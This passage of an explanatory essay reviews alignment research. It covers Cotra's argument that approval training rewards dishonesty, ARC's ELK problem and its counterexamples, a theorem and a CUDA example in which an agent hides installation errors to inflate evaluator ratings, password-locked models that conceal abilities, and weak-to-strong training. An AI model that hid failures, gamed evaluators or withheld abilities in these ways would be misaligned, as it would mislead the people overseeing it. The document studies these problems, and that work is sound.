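The following year Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued more generally that evaluators' errors penalise honesty. She imagines a company training a very capable model on a wide variety of tasks, with much of the reward based on human judgement. The model understands that it is in training and knows a lot about the people who score it. Whenever the evaluators are wrong and the model knows better, a true answer predictably earns less reward than the false one they believe.

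Her example is the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it, even if its evaluators were sincere. Cotra would be very surprised if present-day evaluators had no similar errors. She also expects subtler kinds of manipulation, such as appearing more hardworking or principled, much as a barista can earn more in tips by acting more charming. She calls doing whatever scores best, honest or not, "playing the training game".

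Suppose evaluators are wrong about one question in a hundred, and the model can tell which one. An honest model earns approval on 99 questions and a strategic one on all 100. Their answers to the other 99 are identical, so the strategic model looks honest nearly everywhere. The honest model earns as much approval as the strategic one only if training contains no situation where the model could see that lying would earn more, and it never earns more than the strategic one. The human simulator has the same advantage over the direct translator.

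Cotra also argues that such a model would eventually try to take control from people. That conclusion requires much stronger assumptions, including that the company races to build the most powerful system it can and takes only basic precautions. The claim about honesty assumes only that the people rating the model's answers make errors it can predict. That claim isn't alarming by itself, and Cotra points out that employees, advertisers and politicians all shade the truth for their audiences. She worries that training would instil some strategy other than plain honesty, and nobody knows how that strategy would carry over to higher-stakes situations.

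Her argument is weakest where the reward comes from verified correctness. In the appendices to her essay, she considers making the model justify its answers and agrees that this would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and settle the question. But in economics, policy and parts of biology, people have to weigh softer evidence, and the most persuasive argument isn't always the correct one.

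### Is honesty simpler to learn?

Even if a dishonest strategy would earn the most reward, training might not find it. Among the networks that fit the data, training finds some more easily than others, a tendency called inductive bias. Some researchers think honesty is a particularly simple or natural strategy that training would find more easily.

The SmartVault gives the idea a definite form. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. A direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Developers could therefore add a penalty for complexity to the loss. If L is a reporter's loss on the labels, C its complexity and λ the weight of the penalty, training favours the translator when:

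λ (C_simulator − C_translator) > L_translator − L_simulator

If the labels are perfect, the right-hand side is zero and any advantage in simplicity is enough, but if some are mistaken, the advantage has to exceed the penalty for disagreeing with them. An appeal to simplicity therefore resolves the tie between the two reporters much better than it answers Cotra's argument, in which honesty earns strictly less reward.

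It may not settle the tie either. The human model stays the same size however large the predictor grows, but the dictionary may grow with it. Suppose the predictor represents the world as fields. The dictionary then has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into solid objects before the reporter can give the number of people in a room, and it could become longer than the human model. A language model has also learned from pretraining to predict what people write, so a reporter built on it might need little more to simulate a human.

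Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to locate the diamond, and a translator could reuse it, whereas a simulator must also compute the human's reasoning. They couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would make this difference large enough for the penalty to favour the translator.

Cotra finds the simplicity argument unpersuasive because it assumes training is powerful enough to produce an extraordinarily capable model, yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward. She says she would find it more convincing if researchers could repeatedly predict such failures in advance. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, and then do the same for many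 other abilities.

Defenders of honesty can reasonably reply that this test is too demanding. A model can't exploit its evaluators' errors until it has learned where they are. If the errors are rare and irregular, there is little reward for learning them, and a general habit of telling the truth may survive. If they are systematic, as in Cotra's example of the Church, they are easy to learn, and simplicity is a much weaker reason to expect honesty.

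### Auditing and penalties

Evaluators can recheck some answers with more time and better information, and penalise any lies they find.

The earlier example can include this. Let an accepted answer earn 1 and suppose auditors recheck a share a of accepted answers. If they find a lie, they replace the reward with a penalty of c. Assuming they always recognise a lie when they look, the average reward for a wrong argument that the evaluator accepted is:

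(1 − a) − a·c = 1 − a(1 + c)

Answering "I don't know" earns 0.3 on average, so it earns more than lying when a(1 + c) is more than 0.7, where a is the share of answers that auditors recheck and c is the penalty for a lie. Auditors have to recheck over 35% of answers if the penalty is 1, but only a little over 7% if it is 9. Rare audits with heavy penalties could therefore keep a model honest, provided that the auditors can recognise a lie.

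Auditors who share the evaluators' mistake would approve of the popular falsehood and might punish the truth as a lie, so a penalty of 9 would give the honest astronomer in Cotra's example a stronger reason to keep quiet. Cotra considers a series of increasingly well-informed judges, with sixth-graders checking what the model tells third-graders, ninth-graders checking what it tells sixth-graders, and so on. The hope is that the model learns that someone wiser is always checking. But the series has to end with the best judges the company can hire, and a model that understood this could treat every answer as if those judges would read it. That would remove a lot of dishonesty but leave any that could fool them.

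Developers can also test a model with traps. In Cotra's example, the model is given an apparent chance to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores, and is heavily penalised if it tries. She thinks traps like this would make some kinds of cheating less common even outside the tests, because the model couldn't always tell a trap from a real opportunity. But the model could get better at telling them apart. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely.

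Auditing therefore works best when people can find out the truth, but only with a lot of work. Auditors can spend a week on an answer that an ordinary evaluator judged in five minutes, and the model can't predict which answers they will audit. Auditing helps least in the case the SmartVault was designed to illustrate, where no amount of human checking would reveal the tampering.

### The worst case and the typical case

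Christiano and colleagues chose that case on purpose. Their method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which the proposal would fail. They adopted this standard because they feared that methods that work on today's systems might stop working, without much warning, soon after AI systems surpass people.

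A counterexample of this kind shows that a training method doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how likely the method is to fail in practice. Real networks may share many human concepts, which would keep the dictionary short, and researchers have tried to extract such concepts with probes and consistency methods. Christiano and colleagues report that people who were optimistic about AI safety usually held one of two views. Some expected that reporters trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Others thought that the problem would arise only for superintelligent systems, and that weaker ones could help solve it first.

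In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so he now seems to consider failure the less likely outcome. His estimate covers all those methods together and doesn't measure how often approval training will produce deceptive answers. The remaining 70–80% isn't necessarily safe, because he thinks developers could easily apply workable methods badly.

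The worst case is still useful for deciding what to test, because in it a dishonest model looks honest wherever people can check its answers. Good results on checkable questions are therefore weaker evidence of honesty than they appear. Anyone who relies on the typical case being better has to show that honesty carries over to questions the evaluators can't judge, which requires some independent way of knowing the answers.

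### The ELK prize and ARC's work since

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, $274,000 in total. A prize meant that a proposal had survived the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC published a further counterexample to each of the main prizewinning approaches, so none of them counted as a solution in the worst case.

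One of the prizewinning ideas was to require continuity. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. The video shows the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way. A human simulator would switch from saying that the diamond is gone to saying that it is safe. Developers could penalise such abrupt switches when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC answered that the predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly too.

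Another proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that the truth is more useful than what a person would believe. The reporter could defeat this by using its answers as a code. When asked about things people are unsure of, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, it could give whichever answers passed the most information to the other AI.

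A third approach was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that learns honesty early will keep it, because small updates are enough to preserve it. ARC objected that a predictor might acquire a completely new way of representing the world. The translator would have to learn to translate this new representation from scratch, and adding a human simulator for that part alone could be easier. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

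According to the 2021 report, Christiano put the odds of a worst-case solution at about 50%. Nobody has published one that ARC accepts, and ARC has moved to other approaches. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, Xu was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to understand why a model's outputs normally look good and to raise an alarm when one looks good for a different reason. In the SmartVault, for example, the diamond normally appears on screen because it is in the room, but after tampering it appears because of a picture.

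That work has also slowed. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), giving a personal view, says it has mostly been set aside for now. Nobody has managed to state the hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher doubts that anyone at ARC could explain how the method would work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its parameters instead of from samples of its output. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for networks with random parameters, such an estimate can always be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network. It eventually aims to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if the model never did so in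 testing, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the explanations used for these estimates could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would read them, not a person.

Christiano, who returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

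## Mathematical results on demonstration, evaluation and deception

The SmartVault thought experiment shows how approval training could reward a trick, but it can't establish when such training would have to reward one. Researchers have since proved theorems about what a reward model adds to the human judgements it learned from, and about evaluators who see only part of what a system did.

### Why use a reward model at all?

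Developers can use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a language model in two ways. Two-stage training, the approval training described earlier, first trains a reward model on the choices and then uses it to train the language model. Direct training skips the reward model and adjusts the language model until its probabilities predict the choices. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

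Comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers have repeatedly favoured two-stage training, even though it looks wasteful. The first stage trains a reward model on people's choices. According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source, so the reward model contains at most the information in those choices, and probably less. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers that only the reward model scores, so people add nothing new. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain why the comparisons favour the two-stage method.

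They began by proving that, under ideal conditions, the two methods tie. Direct training treats the log-probability of an answer as its score, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x))))

Two-stage and direct training produce the same model if the scoring functions that the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probability functions that the language model can represent, training finds the exact optimum, this optimum is unique, β is 1, and the reference model gives every answer equal probability.

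Both methods start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The reward model's score r(x, y) therefore equals log π(y | x), where π is the directly trained model. Two-stage training then looks for the best model under that score. By the exponential formula given earlier, this model is proportional to exp(r), which equals π, so both methods produce the same model.

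In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer the false answer B, both methods therefore give B odds of 4 to 1. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for other reference models, with the added assumption that the language model can represent the ideal solution.

### What the theorem implies about imitation

The theorem compares two ways of training on people's choices, direct and two-stage, and neither imitates human answers. A demonstration is an answer somebody wrote, whereas a choice records which of two answers somebody preferred, even if they might not have been able to write either. Suppose 80% of demonstrators write B, but 90% of people choose A when shown both. An ideal imitator answers B 80% of the time, while models trained on the choices, directly or in two stages, answer A 90% of the time. The methods give the same result only when they learn from the same data.

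Swamy and colleagues prove one result about demonstrations, which concerns a method called SPIN. This method trains a model on comparisons in which a demonstrator's answer wins and a fresh answer from the model loses. In a linear version of SPIN, the average update equals the update from ordinary imitation. SPIN adds a term that pushes down the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them, but the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so these pushes cancel on average. On average, the model therefore gains nothing over imitation by practising against its own answers in this way, unless someone or something judges them.

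The puzzle about lost information also disappears when the scorer adds new information. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument would extend to a reward model fitted to a stored set of right-or-wrong labels. But a test suite that runs each new program, or a person who judges each new answer, produces results that were not in the original data. Most verified-outcome training therefore has an advantage that the theorem does not cover.

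### The generation-verification gap

If theory predicts a tie but two-stage training does better in practice, one of the theory's assumptions must fail. Swamy and colleagues attribute the failure to the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one.

A maze illustrates why judging can be easier to learn than demonstrating. To judge a route, you only have to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To guide someone through, you need to know the right direction at every point they might reach. The same kind of network could represent either skill, but the judge's rule is much simpler. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a modest number of human choices could be enough to teach the judge's rule but not the guide's. The second stage of training can then derive the guide's directions from the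 judge's rule, using computation instead of more human data.

The two sets of functions can match one for one without being equally easy to learn. Turning a language model into a scorer only requires adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Turning a scorer into a language model is hard because each token's probability has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are. Direct training has to learn those probabilities from the choices themselves. The data processing inequality still holds, but it limits how much information the data contain, not how much a learner can extract from a limited sample.

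Swamy and colleagues make this precise with a second equivalence. If the second stage loses nothing, two-stage training gives the same result as direct training restricted to models that are optimal for some simple reward function. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without first training a reward model. The theorem assumes that simple reward functions are easier to learn. Many studies of neural networks suggest this, but researchers have not agreed on why it happens.

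### Testing the explanation on summaries

Swamy and colleagues ran the experiments on forum posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate about 117,000 summaries, then used about 93,000 preference pairs both to train the models directly and to fit a reward model. For the second stage, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The optimiser and its settings stayed the same throughout, so only the training pairs differed.

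OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. When the researchers varied the amount of preference data, the two-stage method's win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 points above the direct method's. The reward model could also improve a model already trained directly on the same choices.

A second pass of direct training over the data didn't close the gap, so the number of training steps wasn't the cause. Nearly tripling the second stage's data with extra posts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as ones the same size as it, as one would expect if judging a summary is easier than writing one.

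The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways.

They first cut the summaries to two words, lowering the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. With so little to plan, writing a good summary should be about as easy as recognising one. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, then judged the results on 6,000 posts. The second stage improved the win rate by about 1% at most.

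The other test made judging harder. It replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The second stage did not improve the score, although another pass of direct training raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

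These results are the most persuasive in the paper because the tests could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. But each test changed other things besides the gap. Two-word summaries leave little room for one model to beat another, and the reward model in the ROUGE-L test may have been too inaccurate to help. The main comparison covers one task and fairly small models, and a win means only that GPT-4o preferred the summary. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

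Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model with its own scoring output predicted people's choices better than a language model's log-probabilities did, and took this as a sign that the language model had the harder thing to learn. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same difference in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They present evidence against the claim that language models judge badly on such tasks because they have to be both judge and writer, and conclude that apparently minor design choices can have a large effect on how a reward model generalises. This removes some of the support for the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain the results on two-word summaries.

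Two-stage training can also do worse than direct training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent functions. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, two-stage training did better when the reward model was accurate but half of the language model was frozen. Direct training did better when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. The paper also proves that learning a reward can take fewer examples than direct training, which supports Swamy and colleagues' account.

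### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Even a reward model that perfectly predicts its evaluators will repeat their mistakes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what approval training does when evaluators can't see everything (partial observability), such as when a person rates a reply without seeing the web pages the assistant read.

Let s stand for everything that happened in one attempt at a task, G(s) for its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) for the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator's belief model, B(s′ | o), is the probability they give to s′ having happened after they observe o. Their estimate of the attempt's value is the average over everything they think might have happened:

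G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

Lang and colleagues assume that people use these estimates to compare attempts, choosing between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They also assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the developers wrongly treat the evaluator as having seen everything, the reward model will learn G_obs instead of G, even from unlimited comparisons. Training then favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than the highest J, the average true value.

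Evaluators can overestimate or underestimate an attempt. Let Over(π) be the average overestimate under policy π, counting attempts that aren't overestimated as zero, and let Under(π) be the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to another policy.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher Over and a higher J_obs. It looks better than the alternative, and people overrate it more.
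- Overjustification: the policy has a lower Under but also a lower J. It corrects people's doubts about its work, but does less valuable work as a result.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. Going through every detail for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed, but with no time to help.

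The theorem compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator with one that is actually best. If the first is not actually best and the second does not look best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof only needs some rearranging. For any policy, the difference between how good it looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

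J_obs(π) − J(π) = Over(π) − Under(π)

Write this equation for the trained policy π̂ and for the best policy π*, subtract one from the other, and rearrange:

[Over(π̂) − Over(π*)] + [Under(π*) − Under(π̂)] = [J_obs(π̂) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π̂)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π̂ looks better than π* but is worse. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. If π̂ has the larger overestimate, it shows deceptive inflation, and if it has the smaller underestimate, it shows overjustification.

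The result holds for DPO as well, since direct training learns from the same mistaken choices. Leaving out the reward model offers no protection.

### The hidden installation error

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. To the evaluator, the driver is worth 1, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1.

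An agent that hides a failure leaves the same log as one that stopped after installing the driver. Let p be the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds, and h the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. These are the values for two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested:

| Policy | True value, p = 0.5 | Value to evaluator, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | True value, p = 0.1 | Value to evaluator, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 |
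|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When p is 0.5, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors. If the agent hides errors instead, half its attempts succeed, each worth 11, and half end in a hidden failure, each worth −5, so the policy is worth 3 on average. But an evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), and so values that log at −2. The evaluator therefore values the policy of hiding errors at 4.5, the average of 11 and −2, and training selects the agent that follows it. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the policy's value by an average of 1.5.

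When p is 0.1, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But this evaluator is so suspicious that it judges stopping very harshly. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible, because visible errors at least prove that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it leaves the evaluator 3.5 worse off than stopping would.

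Hiding errors earns more reward than showing them whenever a silent log looks better than a visible failure, which here means that h is below 5/6. Making evaluators suspicious enough to raise h above 5/6 solves the problem when p is above 1/3, because the right policy is then to attempt the installation openly. When p is between 0 and 1/3, the right policy is to stop, but no value of h leads training to that policy. An agent that tries and hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same log as an agent that stopped, so it always looks better than one that stopped. Raising h above 5/6 in this case only replaces the hidden failures with unnecessary open ones.

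In a similar example, an agent is asked to install the programming library NumPy. An ordinary successful installation leaves no message, but the agent can accept a small penalty to produce a long log that proves it succeeded. The agent learns to skip the installation if the evaluator trusts that it worked, and to produce the long log if the evaluator is suspicious. Training never favours the best policy, an ordinary installation, because doing nothing leaves the same log as a success without the risk of a visible failure.

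Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on choices from simulated evaluators. The resulting policies switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and matched the theory in all but four settings in the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations but isn't evidence about real evaluators or language models. The theorem also doesn't show how often training produces deception or how much harm results. It describes a fully optimised policy, and partial observability does no damage if the policy that looks best is also the best.

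The result also depends on the evaluator not knowing the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would judge its average value correctly, even without observing anything. Such an evaluator would trust a log that shows no errors if it came from an agent that always stops, and distrust the same log if it came from one that hides its failures. Being equally suspicious of both agents isn't enough to judge them correctly.

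If a correctness check replaced the evaluator's judgement and tested only whether CUDA runs, it would score a failure the same whether or not the agent reported it. At p = 0.5, showing errors and hiding them would both earn 3.5. The check would remove the reward for hiding failures but wouldn't penalise the agent for hiding them.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Developers could interpret evaluators' feedback differently if they knew what the evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these people thought the hand was holding the ball could use their approval to reward grasping.

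Lang and colleagues had already shown that this approach is limited, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same feedback even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback depends only on an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors would fit every choice the evaluator makes and would teach the agent to hide its failures.

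In four simulated settings, ordinary approval training always produced the wrong policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting didn't determine the answer. They prove that when the feedback does determine the answer, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

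But people don't hold a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré therefore represent an evaluator's belief as a short list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. For code, the features might be security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it works. In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, though one of the pieces contains one. The ratings then don't show how much security flaws matter, so a reward function that rewards them fits the data perfectly.

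Developers can fix this by adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice. Suppose the evaluator rates this code −3 and gives a rating of 2 to code that seems identical apart from the flaw. A flaw is then worth −5, and developers can lower the rating of the code whose flaw went unnoticed. More generally, developers can learn what evaluators value, even when evaluators make mistakes, if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has at some point believed an outcome to have.

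The developers still have to know that the unnoticed flaw exists. Lang and Forré propose taking the true features from the internal representations of a very capable model, and the evaluator's beliefs from a version prompted or trained to think like a human evaluator. They prove that this pair need not use exactly the evaluator's own concepts, as long as it can express every combination of values and feedback the true belief model allows and the feedback leaves no ambiguity. The paper is theoretical and reports no training experiments, and Lang and Forré call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part. In SmartVault terms, the proposal uses a human simulator to interpret people's feedback, but it also needs access to what the capable model knows, and getting that access is the problem ARC was trying to solve.

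### An easy judge and an incomplete one

Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn more from limited feedback when the judge is easier to learn than the task. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that a judge that misses part of the outcome can direct that extra ability towards the wrong goal. The same judge can have both properties, and may be easy to learn because it misses part of the outcome. For example, "the log shows no errors" is a simpler rule than "the software works and the agent reported any problems". A reward model could learn the simpler rule from relatively few comparisons. In the second stage of training, the model could then find ways to satisfy that rule that no person had demonstrated, including suppressing the errors.

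On Swamy and colleagues' account, the advantage of two-stage training should vanish with unlimited data, because direct training could then learn the whole task. The errors that Lang and colleagues describe remain even with unlimited comparisons, which only make the reward model a better copy of the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Removing those errors requires a fuller view of what happened or a good model of what the evaluator believes. Summarising forum posts is a favourable case, because the evaluator can read both the post and the summary. An agent that installs software and leaves only a log is much harder to judge, however many logs people compare.

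## Experiments on how much hidden ability each method brings out

A developer can't predict from theorems about ideal training how much hidden ability a real training run will recover. Measuring this requires knowing how much ability the model already had, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Some researchers have avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. Others train a second copy of the model on correct answers and use its score as the standard for comparison.

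### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do well only when the prompt contains a password. They used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. They trained a capable model with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers with the password and to imitate a much weaker model without it. Without the password, the model looks incompetent, though the ability is still in its parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and used the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

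The experiments covered four tasks: writing programs, solving competition math problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Imitation worked very well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks that needed long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

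The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where training on good demonstrations left the model well short of its score with the password. The researchers think it couldn't reproduce the reference explanations closely because its own skill at the task came from reward training. When they used explanations sampled from the strong model itself, the locked model recovered nearly all of its ability. Christiano's block-stacking robot had the same trouble copying its demonstrations.

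Weak demonstrations also recovered less of the hidden ability. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, an older and less able model, it ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden level, and more demonstrations didn't help. This matters for safety testing because a developer checking a model for a dangerous ability may have only a weaker model's attempts to train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic similarly used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge.

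### Reward without good demonstrations

The researchers then assumed that nobody could write good answers but somebody could recognise them. Their simplest method, expert iteration, has the model answer 640 problems, keeps 64 of the best answers, trains the model to imitate those, and repeats the cycle 50 times. This counts as outcome-based training because the answers the model imitates are chosen by score. They also tried DPO on pairs of the model's answers, one right and one wrong.

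Reward training recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks, but much less on mathematics. The weak model for mathematics was Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that a locked model imitating it hardly ever reached a right answer, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When the researchers locked the models to produce random tokens, reward training couldn't bring out the good behaviour at all. The exponential formula given earlier predicts this, since reward multiplies the probability an answer already has.

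Models first trained to imitate a few answers of middling quality, and then trained with reward, often reached high scores in fewer steps than models trained with reward alone.

In one variation on the programming task, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with GPT-3.5's rating of each program. The model improved faster at first, because a graded score distinguishes nearly correct programs from useless ones. Later it got worse, because the programs GPT-3.5 rated highest weren't always correct. Training on approval eventually removed some of the model's hidden ability, which didn't happen when the model was trained on correctness.

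These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. A password is a simple switch, and a little training may be enough to flip it. In a test of this, tiny models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The weak model had also learned its bad answers by imitating the strong one, so they were at least recognisable attempts. A natural model might never attempt the task, which would leave reward training with no attempts to reward.

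### A weak teacher and a strong student

If people can't produce good demonstrations, they can still supply flawed ones and hope that the model does better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model to imitate those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure what it could do with perfect teaching.

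Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is how far the student gets from its teacher's level towards that ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

In one experiment, the models classified photographs. The weak teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student it taught 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so the PGR was 41.5%. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0.

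The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining computation of the smallest.

| Task | PGR from plain imitation | PGR with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | about 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student, often over 50% with larger teachers | nearly 80% with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | close to 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
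| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the conversations themselves |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, although the researchers had trained them only to imitate. They passed the ceiling described earlier because they imitated imperfectly, learning the task before they learned their teachers' mistakes. With unlimited data and training, they would learn to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and the PGR would fall to zero.

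Weak teaching recovered least on predicting preferences, which should worry anyone who hopes to train reward models this way.

### When the student learns the mistakes too

Students picked up their teachers' errors during training. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

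The kind of mistake in the labels mattered as much as the number. A simplified experiment on science questions compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. In the first set the errors were random, so the student couldn't predict them, and it did much better than its labels. The other set came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own features. The student could easily reproduce that teacher's errors and barely improved on it.

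They made copying even easier by adding the weak model's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. In the terms of the SmartVault argument, the student had become a human simulator, except that it simulated the weak model instead of a human. Its knowledge was presumably unchanged, but repeating the opinion was an easier way to match the labels.

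A language model trained on human writing may predict people's mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main reasons their results could be too optimistic. Surprisingly, their larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than the smaller students did, which suggests that those errors are hard for large models to copy. They also note that the students' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions. The photograph experiment avoids this second problem because its student had been trained without any labels before it received the weak teacher's.

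The best remedy on the language tasks was to let the student back its own judgement. The researchers changed the target of training to a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 or 0, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, while the student leans towards true. Plain imitation would pull the student towards 0.2, but the mixture pulls it towards 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. This works if the student's early leanings come from real knowledge, but it would entrench them even if they didn't. The mixture helped little or did harm on some tasks, especially when the teacher was nearly as capable as the student.

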